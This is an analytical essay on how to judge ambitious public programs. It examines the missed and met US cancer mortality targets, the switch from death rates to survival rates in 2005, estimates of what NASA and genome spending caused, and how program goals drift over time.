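The decline did continue, and by 2023 the rate was 34 per cent below its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). Both sides can claim to have predicted this. In the 1986 article *The Next Fifteen Years*, DeVita predicted that recent advances in treatment would show up in mortality statistics early in the 1990s, which is when the rate began to fall. But the effects of less smoking were due at about the same time, so the date alone doesn't establish who was right about the cause.

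The later decline doesn't contradict Bailar's description of the earlier period. Fortune (2004) reported that the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was still about the same as in 1970 and 1950. Over the same half-century, the rate had fallen by 59 per cent for heart disease and 69 per cent for stroke.

The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. Cancer mortality peaked in 1991, twenty years after the cancer act, at about 7 per cent above the 1970 rate. A 34 per cent fall from that peak leaves mortality roughly 29 per cent lower than in 1970. The 29 per cent figure is fairer for a program that began in 1971, and it is still a large improvement.

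### The goal for the year 2000

Congress's hope of conquering cancer by 1976 had come from Mary Lasker's campaign, but the National Cancer Institute set the next deadline itself. By January 1984, DeVita had promised on national television to halve cancer mortality by 2000, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Committed to 50 Percent Mortality Reduction by 2000*.

Sources disagree about what the institute meant to halve. Its draft plan, which its advisory board approved in July 1985 subject to revisions, aimed for half the rate that forecasters then projected for 2000. That projection allowed for a continuing rise in lung cancer, according to excerpts from the plan in The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*. A year later DeVita described the goal as half of the 1980 level. In 1989 Greenwald, who ran the division responsible for much of the work, gave no baseline in *National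 Cancer Institute Strategies in Cancer Prevention*.

The planners calculated in the draft plan that a steep fall in smoking, together with a rise in survival of 1.5 per cent each year over the year before, would bring the mortality rate to half of the projection. DeVita's version, a rate 50 per cent below the 1980 level, was stricter and closer to what a television viewer would have understood, but the difference was small. Mortality had been rising by about 0.4 per cent a year, which would have made it 8 per cent higher in 2000 than in 1980. Half of that projected rate would have been 46 per cent below the 1980 level.

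The institute missed both versions by a wide margin. On the 2000 standard, the rate fell by about 4 per cent, from 210 in 1984, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*, to 200.8 in 1999.

DeVita had explained where the reduction would come from, so we can see what went wrong. Halving the share of people who smoke by 1990 would cut deaths by 15 per cent, and wider screening for breast and cervical cancer would cut them by 3 per cent. Existing treatments, given to everyone who needed them, would contribute 10 to 15 per cent, and new treatments another 10. These add up to 38 to 43 per cent. The rest presumably had to come from Americans eating less fat and more fibre, for which he gave no estimate. The plan's target was for no more than 15 per cent of adults to be smoking by 2000, but about 25 per cent still smoked in 1995.

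Critics accused the institute of promising too much, and it stopped mentioning the goal well before 2000, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003).

### Later goals and how they turned out

In 1996 the American Cancer Society, a charity, set itself the goal of halving the 1990 cancer death rate by 2015. The American Cancer Society (2016) estimated, by extending the trend from 2010 to 2014, that the rate had fallen by 26 per cent, or 32 per cent for men and 22 per cent for women. Some cancers met or came close to the goal. Among men, the death rate fell by 53 per cent for prostate cancer, 47 per cent for bowel cancer and 45 per cent for lung cancer. Among women, it fell by 39 per cent for breast cancer but only 8 per cent for lung cancer. For all the less common cancers together, it fell by 13 per cent in men and 17 per cent in women.

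The federal government sets health targets every ten years under the name Healthy People. The target for 2000 was a modest drop of 2 or 3 per cent in the cancer death rate from 1987, and the country met it. The target for 2010 was a fall of 21 per cent, from 200.8 to 158.6 deaths per 100,000 people, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Healthy People 2010 Midcourse Review*. The rate in 2010 was about 173, a fall of 14 per cent.

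The target for 2020 was 161.4, easier than the one the country had just missed. Targeted Oncology's *Healthy People 2020 Initiative Demonstrates Progress on the Status of Cancer* reports that the United States met it, with the rate falling 15 per cent between 2007 and 2017. Men, Black Americans and people in rural areas did not reach the target, although their rates fell faster than those of other groups.

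In February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the National Cancer Institute, announced a goal to "eliminate the suffering and death" from cancer by 2015, the most ambitious goal since 1976. He compared it to putting a man on the Moon in a decade in remarks to The Cancer Letter. He stressed that he had not promised to eliminate cancer itself, since patients might live with it as people live with diabetes. A National Cancer Policy Board report that year estimated that much stronger prevention efforts could cut cancer mortality by 29 per cent by 2015.

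In 2016 President Barack Obama put Vice President Joe Biden in charge of the first Cancer Moonshot, which aimed to make ten years' worth of progress in five. As President, Biden relaunched it in 2022 with the goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years.

The table gives the yearly fall that each goal needed, where anyone can calculate one.

| Goal | Target | Yearly fall needed | What happened | Verdict |
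|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1970 | Conquest by 1976 | None defined | Mortality was still rising in 1976 | Missed |
| National Cancer Institute, 1984 | Half the 1980 rate, or half the projected rate, by 2000 | About 4% | About 4% lower in 1999 than in 1984 | Missed |
| Healthy People 2000 | 2–3% below 1987 | 0.2% | Target reached by the mid-1990s | Met |
| American Cancer Society, 1996 | Half the 1990 rate by 2015 | 2.7% | 26% lower | Missed, about half achieved |
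| Healthy People 2010 | 21% below 1999 | 2.1% | 14% lower | Missed |
| Von Eschenbach, 2003 | No suffering or death by 2015 | None, since a percentage fall never reaches zero | Almost 600,000 deaths in 2015 | Missed |
| Healthy People 2020 | 10% below 2007 | 0.8% | 15% lower by 2017 | Met overall, missed in some groups |
| Moonshot, 2016 | Ten years' progress in five | No measure given | Nothing to compare | Cannot be scored |
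| Moonshot, 2022 | Half the rate by 2047 | 2.7% | Too early to say | Open |
| Healthy People 2030 | 122.7, from 149.1 in 2018 | 1.6% | 142.3 in 2022 | Open, behind schedule |

The 2016 Moonshot's goal was worded too loosely to score fairly. One possible test is whether deaths began to fall twice as fast, and they did not. Mortality fell by an average of 1.5 per cent a year from 2001 to 2017, according to the American Hospital Association's *Cancer death rates continue to decline*, and by about 1.2 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022. But Biden never promised faster falls in mortality, research begun in 2016 would not have saved many lives by 2022, and the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted cancer care.

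### Ambition and the existing trend

A percentage fall over many years is easier to judge as a yearly rate. If mortality falls by a share F over n years, the average yearly fall g is

g = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

The 34 per cent fall in the mortality rate over the 32 years from 1991 to 2023 works out to 1 − 0.66^(1/32), or about 1.3 per cent a year. Halving the rate in 25 years requires 1 − 0.5^(1/25), or about 2.7 per cent a year, which is about twice as fast as the fall since the 1991 peak. At 1.3 per cent a year, halving takes about 53 years. If that pace continues from 2022, the rate in 2047 will be about 103 per 100,000, compared with the Moonshot's target of about 71.

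The declines that Fortune reported for heart disease and stroke, which were among the great successes of modern medicine, averaged roughly 1.8 and 2.3 per cent a year over half a century. Both were slower than the Moonshot requires, which suggests how hard its goal is to meet.

The American Cancer Society's challenge was even harder than it looked. The society set it in 1996 but used 1990 as the baseline, and by 1994 the cancer death rate had fallen by less than 1 per cent. To meet the goal, the rate had to fall by about 3.2 per cent a year over the remaining 21 years.

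Five of the finished goals in the table have a yearly rate. The two that the country met needed 0.2 and 0.8 per cent a year, and the three that it missed needed 2.1 per cent or more. So targets near or below the trend succeeded more often. This is weak evidence for any general rule, because all five goals concern the same death rate over overlapping years and so are not independent. The death rate's one obvious change of direction, at its 1991 peak, came seven years after the institute announced its goal and soon after the government published its targets for 2000. But smoking had been declining since the 1960s, so the timing does not show that either goal caused the turn.

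The targets for individual cancers in Healthy People 2010 help a little, because each cancer has its own trend. The government aimed for a fall of 10 per cent in prostate cancer deaths and 11 per cent in melanoma deaths. Prostate cancer deaths were already dropping quickly, and by 2010 they had fallen by about 30 per cent. Melanoma deaths had not been dropping beforehand, and they did not fall over the period. How easy a target was to meet depended on how far it was from that cancer's existing trend, so the percentage alone was a poor guide.

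Meeting a target may therefore depend more on how it was set than on the work done towards it. The country could have met the 2020 target with about half the progress it was already making. When the American Cancer Society reviewed its own failure, it argued for a "sweet spot" between forecasting what would happen anyway and setting a challenge so unrealistic that it paralyses people. Assessors should expect goals in that range to be missed sometimes.

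A target close to the trend can still be useful as a warning. The government set its 2030 target for the cancer death rate by projecting the existing decline. *Reduce the overall cancer death rate*, a page from ODPHP, the federal office that runs Healthy People, gives the status as "improving". That label reports only the direction of change, and the rate has been falling too slowly since 2018 to meet the target. It would have to fall by about 1.8 per cent a year from 2022 to reach 122.7 by 2030.

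### How survival replaced deaths in 2005

Von Eschenbach announced his goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015 without saying how to measure either. In June 2003 Susan Love, a surgeon on the institute's advisory board, asked him how he would know in 2015 that he had succeeded. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003), he replied that the measures still had to be developed. He expected to track falling mortality and longer survival for some years, and said deaths from cancer would eventually fall to zero.

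He defended the deadline by comparing progress against cancer to a penny that doubles every day for a month. Most of the money arrives in the last few days, and he put cancer research at about day 20. Knowledge and computing power may well have been growing exponentially, but cancer mortality was not falling at that kind of accelerating rate, and he gave no reason to expect that it would.

Two years later, survival had become the main measure. At a Senate hearing in May 2005, Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who was having chemotherapy for Hodgkin's lymphoma, asked what would happen by 2015. Von Eschenbach said two out of three patients could already expect to be survivors and the institute intended to "close that gap". Specter asked whether he meant all three, and von Eschenbach said yes. He also said an extra $600 million a year could bring the date forward to 2010.

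Von Eschenbach was more careful about the date in the written answer, which the institute released that July, but not about the measure. In *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, he now asked for $4.2 billion over five years and conceded that the goal "may not be fully achievable by 2010". He wrote that 65 per cent of patients could expect to survive, and that raising this to 90 per cent by 2010 "could mean an additional 850,000 lives saved", but he did not show how he had calculated that number.

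This was measure substitution, because the goal implied a count of deaths and von Eschenbach replaced it with a survival rate, which can rise while deaths stay the same. Someone who dies of cancer six years after diagnosis counts as a survivor in these figures. Overdiagnosis alone could produce the whole improvement. If doctors found 250 harmless tumours for every 100 cancers they were already finding, survival would rise from 65 to 90 per cent without preventing any deaths.

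Three researchers at a veterans' hospital in Vermont, Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and Gilbert Welch, made this objection at once. *Money Would Speed Progress, NCI Says, But Backs Off Meeting 2015 Goal* (Goldberg, 2005) reported that they had compared changes in five-year survival since 1950 with changes in mortality for the most common American cancers and had found no relationship. Stomach cancer had the largest fall in mortality, but its survival rate had risen only from 12 to 19 per cent. Survival had risen from 40 to 94 per cent for prostate cancer and from 49 to 88 per cent for melanoma, while mortality from both was stable or rising.

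Von Eschenbach may have believed that the two measures meant the same thing. The institute had used survival to report progress for decades, and Bailar and Smith had criticised it for that in 1986. At that time its public goal was to halve mortality, but it told the public about its progress in terms of survival.

By March 2006, von Eschenbach was preparing to leave to run the Food and Drug Administration. Goldberg and Goldberg (2006) reported in *As Von Eschenbach Prepares For New Assignment, 2015 Goal Faces Uncertainty* that the future of his goal was already uncertain, nine years before its deadline.

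### The figures for 2026

In January 2026 the American Cancer Society announced that five-year relative survival for all cancers had reached 70 per cent for the first time, among people diagnosed from 2015 to 2021. It had been about half in the mid-1970s and 63 per cent in the mid-1990s. The society called this a "stunning victory". Officials had hoped to reach 70 per cent sooner, and Healthy People had set it as the target for 2010. In 1984 The Cancer Letter had written of a prospect of 75 per cent or more within 16 years.

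The new figure deserves more trust than the survival claims of 2005, because mortality has been falling too. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) also reports that survival among people whose cancer had already spread to distant organs rose from 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 35 per cent. Earlier detection and overdiagnosis cannot easily explain that rise, because they mostly add patients with small, early tumours. Survival rose from 32 to 62 per cent for all patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and from 7 to 22 per cent for all those with liver cancer.

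Even these comparisons can mislead. Modern scans find small secondary tumours that older machines missed, so some patients who would once have been classed as having localised disease are now classed as having advanced disease. These patients were among the sickest in the localised group but are healthier than most in the advanced group, so moving them raises the average survival of both groups without anyone living longer. However, better scans alone would not lower the death rate, so they cannot account for all of the progress.

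The society also estimates that the fall in mortality since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths. This is how many more people would have died if the rate had stayed at its peak. The figure includes the effect of everything that lowered the rate, so it is not an estimate of the lives saved by cancer research.

The American Cancer Society expects 626,140 Americans to die of cancer in 2026, about twice the 300,000 a year in Lasker's 1969 memo. Deaths have risen because the population is much larger and older, even though the age-adjusted death rate is well below its 1969 level.

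## Estimating what the program itself caused

Cancer mortality in the United States has fallen by about a third since 1991, but some of that fall would have happened without the War on Cancer. To find the program's share, an assessor has to estimate how much mortality would have fallen anyway (the counterfactual) and subtract that from the total fall. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the assessor approximates it.

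The economist Robert Fogel made this kind of reasoning famous in 1964. He calculated what it would have cost in 1890 to move rail freight by canal, river and wagon instead, and concluded that without railways the American economy would have been only a few per cent smaller, although most people assumed that railways had built it. In 1966, while Apollo was under way, he applied the railway analogy to space. Kantor and Whalley cite him as an early sceptic about whether mission-oriented research would produce much of commercial value.

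### Three kinds of evidence that fall short

A before-and-after comparison assumes that outcomes would have stayed the same without the program, which works only if nothing else changed. This method would have made the National Cancer Act look harmful in 1991, when cancer mortality peaked, and highly successful by 2023. Neither comparison separates the program's effects from those of the rise and decline of smoking.

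Spin-off lists have a different fault, which is that they don't show how much later the technologies would have arrived without the program. NASA has counted magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) among its spin-offs. It may well have helped, but physicists had discovered the effect behind MRI in the 1940s, and the chemist Paul Lauterbur published the first MRI image in 1973 while working at a university. If an invention is worth $1 billion a year and a program makes it arrive three years earlier, the program's contribution is about $3 billion, however long the invention stays in use. A 1972 survey of space scientists, which Kantor and Whalley also cite, found that NASA's part in developing technology had mostly been incremental.

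Agencies also commission studies of their economic impact. NASA's (2024) study for fiscal year 2023, conducted by researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, covers the whole agency and its Moon to Mars campaign. Analysts usually produce such figures with an input-output model, which tracks money from the agency to its contractors and their suppliers, and from all their employees to the shops where they spend their wages. Even an accurate total reveals little about the program's own effect, since the government would also have created jobs and sales by spending the same money on roads. Job counts can also mislead because a new technology destroys jobs as well as creating them, and the new ones may be worse paid or less secure, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

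### How Kantor and Whalley built a comparison

NASA hired firms that were already good at what it needed. Boeing and IBM might have grown quickly in the 1960s without a Moon program, so comparing NASA's contractors with other companies would exaggerate the effect of its money. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley looked for places that were likely to receive NASA money for reasons unrelated to how fast they would have grown anyway.

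Kantor and Whalley began with a list of the technologies that a space program requires. They took it from National Intelligence Estimates written after 1958, which were secret CIA reports on Soviet space technology that the government has since declassified. They could not use NASA's own choices, because NASA favoured fields in which American firms were ahead. Soviet engineers had to solve many of the same problems without American suppliers, so their choices did not reflect American strengths.

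They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same scientific terms. A computer program scored each patent by how closely its wording matched the CIA reports, and the researchers combined the scores for each industry in each county. If an industry's score in a county was above the median, it had been working on technologies needed for spaceflight before the United States planned to go to the Moon.

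Finally, they compared growth across 86 urban counties and 19 industries, using manufacturing censuses from 1947 to 1992. Two industries, transport equipment and electronics, received nearly 90 per cent of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors. If NASA's money caused growth, high-scoring places should have pulled ahead in those two industries after 1958 but not in others. Economists call this method a *triple difference*, and invented figures show how it works.

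| Growth after 1958 | High patent score | Low patent score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space industries | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Other industries | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

The high-scoring places grew 5 points faster even in industries that NASA hardly used, perhaps because they were more inventive in general. Subtracting those 5 points from the 40-point gap leaves an estimated effect of 35 points.

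The method fails if the high-scoring places were already pulling ahead before the space race. In the 2023 working paper, Kantor and Whalley found that high-scoring places and others followed almost the same trends from 1947 to 1958. Allowing for military spending and for the number of scientists in each county made little difference to their results.

### What the space race did to output, jobs and productivity

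The final results appeared in the American Economic Review in September 2025. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the cost of its materials) grew by 35 to 50 per cent in the favoured places and industries, relative to others. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The firms got bigger without becoming noticeably more productive. The effects were no larger around 1990 than in the 1960s, although benefits should grow as other firms learn to use a technology.

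Whalley put the *fiscal multiplier*, the extra output from each dollar of government spending, at about 0.3. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The multiplier leaves out the value of landing on the Moon, so a figure of 0.3 does not mean that NASA wasted the other 70 cents. Whalley thinks people should judge a mission mainly by how much they value completing it.

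In the 2023 version, Kantor and Whalley gave a multiplier of 1.6 and described the economic effects as "meaningful", but in the abstract of the published article they call them "only modest". They did not explain the revision in the interview. In the working paper, they divided the estimated gain in output by the estimated gain in NASA spending, which makes the multiplier sensitive to changes in either estimate. They also scaled value added up to total output, which includes the materials that firms buy from one another and so gives a larger multiplier.

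The benchmark changed as well. The 2023 working paper compared its multiplier of 1.6 with a typical figure of 1.8 from studies of local spending, and concluded that the space race had worked much like any other government spending. By the published figures, it did worse. The working paper also reported a return of 77 per cent, but calculated it from the same output estimates as the old multiplier, so that return can't be treated as a finding of the published study. In both versions, the favoured industries grew and productivity did not detectably improve.

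In the working paper, Kantor and Whalley acknowledged several limits. They studied only manufacturing and only NASA's payments to contractors, which left out research at universities and at NASA's own centres. That research was probably more basic and may have spread more useful knowledge. They measured productivity from revenue, which mixes changes in price with changes in quantity and quality. They also left out benefits to other countries. Because the study compares places, it would also miss any gain from NASA's electronics work that helped factories everywhere equally.

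Some of the local growth could also have come at the expense of other places. Inventors moved to the space counties, but Kantor and Whalley concluded that this migration was too small to make the national effect differ much from the local one.

Kantor attributes the missing spillovers to Apollo combining and speeding up existing ideas without adding much new knowledge. If he is right, this may also explain why Apollo met its deadline, since research that extends familiar technology is easier to schedule but less likely to produce discoveries that other industries can use.

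### Dividing up the averted cancer deaths

New cancer treatments soon become available across the country, so researchers cannot estimate the effect of cancer research by comparing counties. They use simulations instead. *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) uses computer models of the American population to estimate how many people would have died of five common cancers if prevention, screening and treatment had not advanced.

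| Cancer | Deaths averted | Through prevention or screening | Through better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast (women) | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Bowel | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate (from 1990) | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | Negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 80% | 20% |

The total is larger than the American Cancer Society's 4.8 million for all cancers because the society assumed that the rate would have stayed at its 1991 peak. Goddard and colleagues started in 1975 and, for lung cancer, assumed that Americans would have kept smoking as they did before the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which warned that cigarettes cause cancer.

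The division of credit between screening and treatment also depends on which is counted first. Suppose that 100 people would die without any advances, that either screening or better treatment alone would save 30 of them, and that both together would save 50. The total is less than 60 because either one would save some of the same patients. Goddard and colleagues counted treatment first, which in this example would credit treatment with 30 lives and screening with the 20 it added. Counting screening first would reverse those numbers. The order hardly affects the overall result, since most of the averted deaths were from lung cancer, where almost all the benefit came from less smoking.

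The selection of cancers matters more, because these five account for 42 per cent of cancer deaths. The models leave out childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer, where drugs have made some of the largest differences. Treatment's share across all cancers could therefore be higher than 20 per cent, though these diseases are too rare to raise it very far.

Goddard and colleagues did not estimate how much the 1971 program contributed, but their figures help narrow the question. Less smoking accounts for 3.39 million of the averted deaths, or 57 per cent. The campaign against smoking was well under way when Nixon signed the cancer act. Cigarette packets had carried warnings since 1966, and a ban on radio and television advertising had taken effect in January 1971. Much of the later decline in smoking came from taxes and smoking bans. The National Cancer Institute deserves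 some credit, since it paid for research on tobacco and, in the 1990s, for campaigns in 17 states, but most of these deaths would probably have been averted without the Act. The same is probably true of many of the 160,000 averted cervical cancer deaths, because doctors were already using the Pap smear in the 1950s.

That leaves about 2.4 million deaths, mostly from breast, bowel and prostate cancer, on which the enlarged program could have had a stronger influence. Even there, the program shares the credit. A British company developed tamoxifen, one of the most important breast cancer drugs, while trials funded by the National Cancer Institute helped to show which patients should take it after surgery. The network that ran those trials dated from the 1950s and the institute from 1937, so the program's effect should be estimated by comparison with a smaller institute rather than with none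 at all.

A more useful question is how much sooner treatments arrived because of the extra money. Better treatment averted about 770,000 breast cancer deaths over 45 years, or about 17,000 a year. If the Act brought all these treatments forward by five years, it averted roughly 85,000 of those deaths by 2020, and probably more, because treatment was saving more people each year later in the period. If it brought them forward by one year, the figure is about 17,000. Both periods are illustrative, and mortality data alone can't show the true one. To estimate it, an assessor would have to find out, for each treatment, who else was working on it and how far they had got.

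### Battelle's 141 dollars

The best-known figure for the Human Genome Project is a return of $141 for every dollar spent. It comes from a study by Battelle (2011), a research organisation in Ohio. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold sequencing machines, funded the study. President Obama cited it in his 2013 State of the Union address (*Did the human genome project really have a trillion dollar impact?*, 2013).

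Battelle's analysts added up spending on the Human Genome Project, later federal spending on genomics, and the business of every American company they classed as part of the genomics industry. The total was $265 billion between 1988 and 2010. They then used an input-output model to add the sales of suppliers and the spending of employees, which tripled the total to $796 billion. Dividing this by the project's cost, $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, gave about $140 for every dollar spent.

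The benefits in this ratio therefore include later research, but the costs do not. Battelle put the combined cost of the project and the later federal research at $12.8 billion, and using that figure would lower the ratio to about 62. Leaving out the ripple effects as well would lower it to about 21. Even then, the costs would not include private investors' money.

Economists also objected to Battelle's method. In Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University said that the people who sequenced the genome were a cost of the project, yet Battelle had counted their pay as a benefit. By this method, a project that took twice as many people to produce the same sequence would look better. Martin Grueber, who co-wrote the report, agreed that the money could have gone to lower taxes instead, but said "we weren't getting engaged in that discussion". The head of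 Life Technologies called the method "actually pretty conservative".

In 2013 Battelle raised its estimate of the economic impact to $965 billion, or $178 per dollar spent on the project, this time in a report for United for Medical Research, a group that lobbies for more NIH funding. United for Medical Research (2013) puts the federal investment in all the research behind that total at $14.5 billion, which works out at about $67 per dollar. In *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy*, Cossins (2013) reports that the economist Julia Lane called the numbers "ridiculous". Other critics said the project should be judged by its effect on health. Battelle had conceded in 2011 that economic impact might not be the best measure of a public program's success.

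The 141-to-1 figure also counts the whole genomics industry as a result of the project, which implies that the industry would not have existed without the project. But Applied Biosystems was selling sequencing machines before the project began, and by 1998 Celera was willing to sequence the genome with private money.

### What free access added

If Celera would have produced a sequence anyway, the public project's contribution was partly to make the data free. The economist Heidi Williams found a way to measure this in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, published in 2013. When the two drafts appeared in 2001, Celera had sequenced some genes that the public project had not. Celera charged companies for access to its data and required a licence for commercial use. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public laboratories had sequenced it and posted the sequence online,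 which they had done for all of the genes by 2003.

Williams compared Celera's genes with others that had been public from the start. Celera's genes had 20 to 30 per cent less later research on their links to disease and fewer diagnostic tests based on them, and the gap lasted for years after they entered the public domain. The public laboratories might have sequenced the most promising genes first, so she also followed Celera's genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public.

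The result supports the project's policy of releasing data within a day, but it does not measure how much research the whole project caused. Some scientists who avoided Celera's genes probably worked on free ones instead, so total research would have fallen by less than the gap between the two groups. The finding is also specific to Celera's terms. In 2019, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found no significant effect of gene patents on later research.

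### Returns to research, and what else the money could buy

The small spillovers from Apollo are unusual. In a 2019 study, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used the NIH's funding rules to estimate how its grants affect private patenting. Review panels rank applications within a scientific field, but separate institutes pay for research on particular diseases, so some diseases get more money than others for reasons unrelated to how promising the science is. Each extra $10 million led to between two and three additional patents at private companies, about half of them for diseases other than the one the grants were for. Cancer funding may likewise have produced benefits that cancer statistics don't include. But the study counted patents rather than treatments, and it covered ordinary grants, most of them for work that scientists had proposed themselves.

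In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the effect of research spending on the whole American economy. They read the history of every large postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies, excluded changes that economic conditions might have prompted, and tracked what followed the rest. After an increase in non-defence research, productivity rose slowly, and the gain became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They found little evidence of a lasting gain from defence research.

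They estimated the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210 per cent. The approximate calculation is

return = elasticity × (output ÷ research capital)

where the elasticity is the percentage rise in output from a 1 per cent rise in research capital, the accumulated stock of past research. Their elasticity for non-defence research is about 0.06, and that stock has averaged 3.9 per cent of national output. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so an extra dollar of research capital adds roughly $1.50 to output every year until the knowledge goes out of date.

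This is hard to reconcile with the space race study, because NASA received the largest part of the extra money in these budget increases. But the increases also paid for basic research and for work at universities and government laboratories, which Kantor and Whalley did not study, and gains that spread across the country would show up only in national figures. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cannot separate one agency's effect from another's. NIH or university research could have produced most of the gain while NASA spent most of the money, so their high average return is weak evidence that Apollo itself had a high return.

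Funding cuts provide another test. The American military reduced its research contracts with universities by nearly 70 per cent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. According to Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*, Daniel Gross, Bhaven Sampat and Hansen Zhang found that the universities and fields that had depended most on this money later published less and trained fewer PhDs. Innovation that drew on the affected science also declined across the country. Other funders evidently did not replace all of the lost money, which makes it less plausible that all publicly funded research would have happened anyway.

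High returns elsewhere also raise the standard a mission has to meet. Its *opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of the same money and people. If ordinary research grants return 150 per cent, replacing them with a mission that returns 50 per cent is a loss, although the mission would be an excellent investment compared with leaving the money in the bank.

A sudden surge of research money causes problems because scientists take many years to train. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, then held it almost flat. Laboratories had hired many young researchers during the increase, and Issues in Science and Technology reports that the success rate of grant applications then fell from 30 to 12 per cent. Most of the new researchers never found a permanent university post, and applicants with such a low chance of funding have good reason to propose safe projects.

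## Recognising when a program has moved away from its goal

Few programs that last for decades keep their original goal. Managers learn that the problem isn't what they expected, governments change, and money runs short. Goal drift can rescue a program or hide its failure, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which. It takes five main forms, which an assessor can usually detect by comparing dated documents.

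| Form of drift | Sign to look for | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the goal | The date or a key word differs between two official texts | US plan to end homelessness, 2010 |
| Replacing the measure | Progress reports stop giving the figure that the goal implied | National Cancer Institute, 2005 |
| Relabelling existing work | A heading covers more money, but the projects are the same | Cancer prevention research, early 1980s |
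| Keeping the organisation after its goal | Officials choose the next goal to suit the staff and equipment they have | NASA after 1969 |
| Moving to a more promising question | Researchers report a negative result and start different work | Cancer virus program, 1964–1978 |

### Changes of wording, measure and label

In 2010 the American government published a plan to end homelessness among veterans and the chronically homeless by 2015, and among families by 2020. This was a social program rather than a technological one, but the rewording of its goal is well documented. Henrekson and colleagues quote a study by David Lucas and Christopher Boudreaux, which found that federal spending more than doubled while total homelessness fell by only 9 per cent. The government met none of its four objectives and delayed, revised or curtailed each of them. Officials moved the date for chronic homelessness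 to 2017. In 2015 they also defined an "end" to homelessness as making it rare, brief and non-recurring. Few readers of the 2010 plan would have understood the word that way, though the new definition may be more sensible, since no government can stop everyone from ever losing a home.

People also reword goals in retrospect. For the twentieth anniversary of the cancer act, the Journal of the National Cancer Institute published statements from people who had run the program, under the title *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991). Vincent DeVita wrote that the hope of success by 1976 had been "too optimistic, and everyone knew that", although Congress had unanimously endorsed that hope in 1970.

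The institute replaced a measure in 2005, when its director began to describe the goal of eliminating cancer deaths in terms of five-year survival. An assessor should worry when the old figure stops being reported, but quoting survival is not always a sign of concealment. Nixon wrote in the 1991 collection that survival had "increased dramatically", but he said in the same sentence that the death rate had risen moderately, so readers could compare the two.

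Relabelling is harder to prove, because the money does pay for real research. In the early 1980s the institute's officials told Congress that they were already supporting a lot of basic research in prevention. "It was called molecular biology," DeVita recalled. At one point in that decade the institute had about a quarter of the NIH budget and paid for half of the country's molecular biology. Some of this work may well have helped to prevent cancer later, but the label was so broad that almost any study of cells would count as prevention research.

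Henrekson and colleagues use a narrower budget category and report that prevention's share of the institute's spending fell from 11 per cent in 2000 to 7 per cent in 2010. But the total budget grew from $3.3 billion to $5.1 billion, so prevention received about $360 million in both years. Inflation reduced the value of that sum by about a fifth, a smaller cut in real terms than the shares suggest. To check for relabelling, an assessor needs the list of projects under each heading as well as the totals.

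### NASA after July 1969

Congress had created NASA in 1958 with broad duties in aviation and space, so it was expected to continue after the Moon landing. In September 1969 a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle, a lunar base and a crewed flight to Mars, possibly in the 1980s. President Nixon was unwilling to fund the whole plan. NASA had planned ten Moon landings, but it cancelled one in January 1970 and two more that September. Apollo 13 turned back after an oxygen tank exploded, so only six crews landed, the last in December 1972.

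NASA's spending fell from $5.9 billion in 1966 to about $3.3 billion in 1975, despite high inflation. Its share of federal spending fell from 4.4 per cent to about 1 per cent. The cuts started three years before the first Moon landing, when the Vietnam War and new social programs were competing for the same money, so reaching the goal cannot have been their only cause.

The Shuttle was the one large item on Agnew's list that Nixon approved, in January 1972. NASA had wanted it largely to supply the space station. With the station postponed, officials needed another justification and promised cheap, routine transport to orbit. They forecast about fifty flights a year at roughly $10 million each (less than $60 million in 2010 dollars). The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, never more than nine times in a year, and each flight cost more than $1 billion on average in 2010 dollars.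 Fourteen astronauts died in two accidents. The Shuttle also launched the Hubble Space Telescope and carried most of the International Space Station into orbit, so it did eventually serve a space station, as NASA had first intended.

NASA had the engineers and launch sites before it had a goal for them. This is typical of an organisation that has outlived its goal, but keeping a skilled workforce together can still be worthwhile, since rebuilding one takes years.

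In December 2017 President Donald Trump told NASA to send astronauts back to the Moon. The program, later named Artemis, has had several target dates for its first landing.

| Date of the plan | First landing |
|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | 2028 |
| March 2019 | 2024 |
| November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest |
| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 |
| February 2026 | 2028 |

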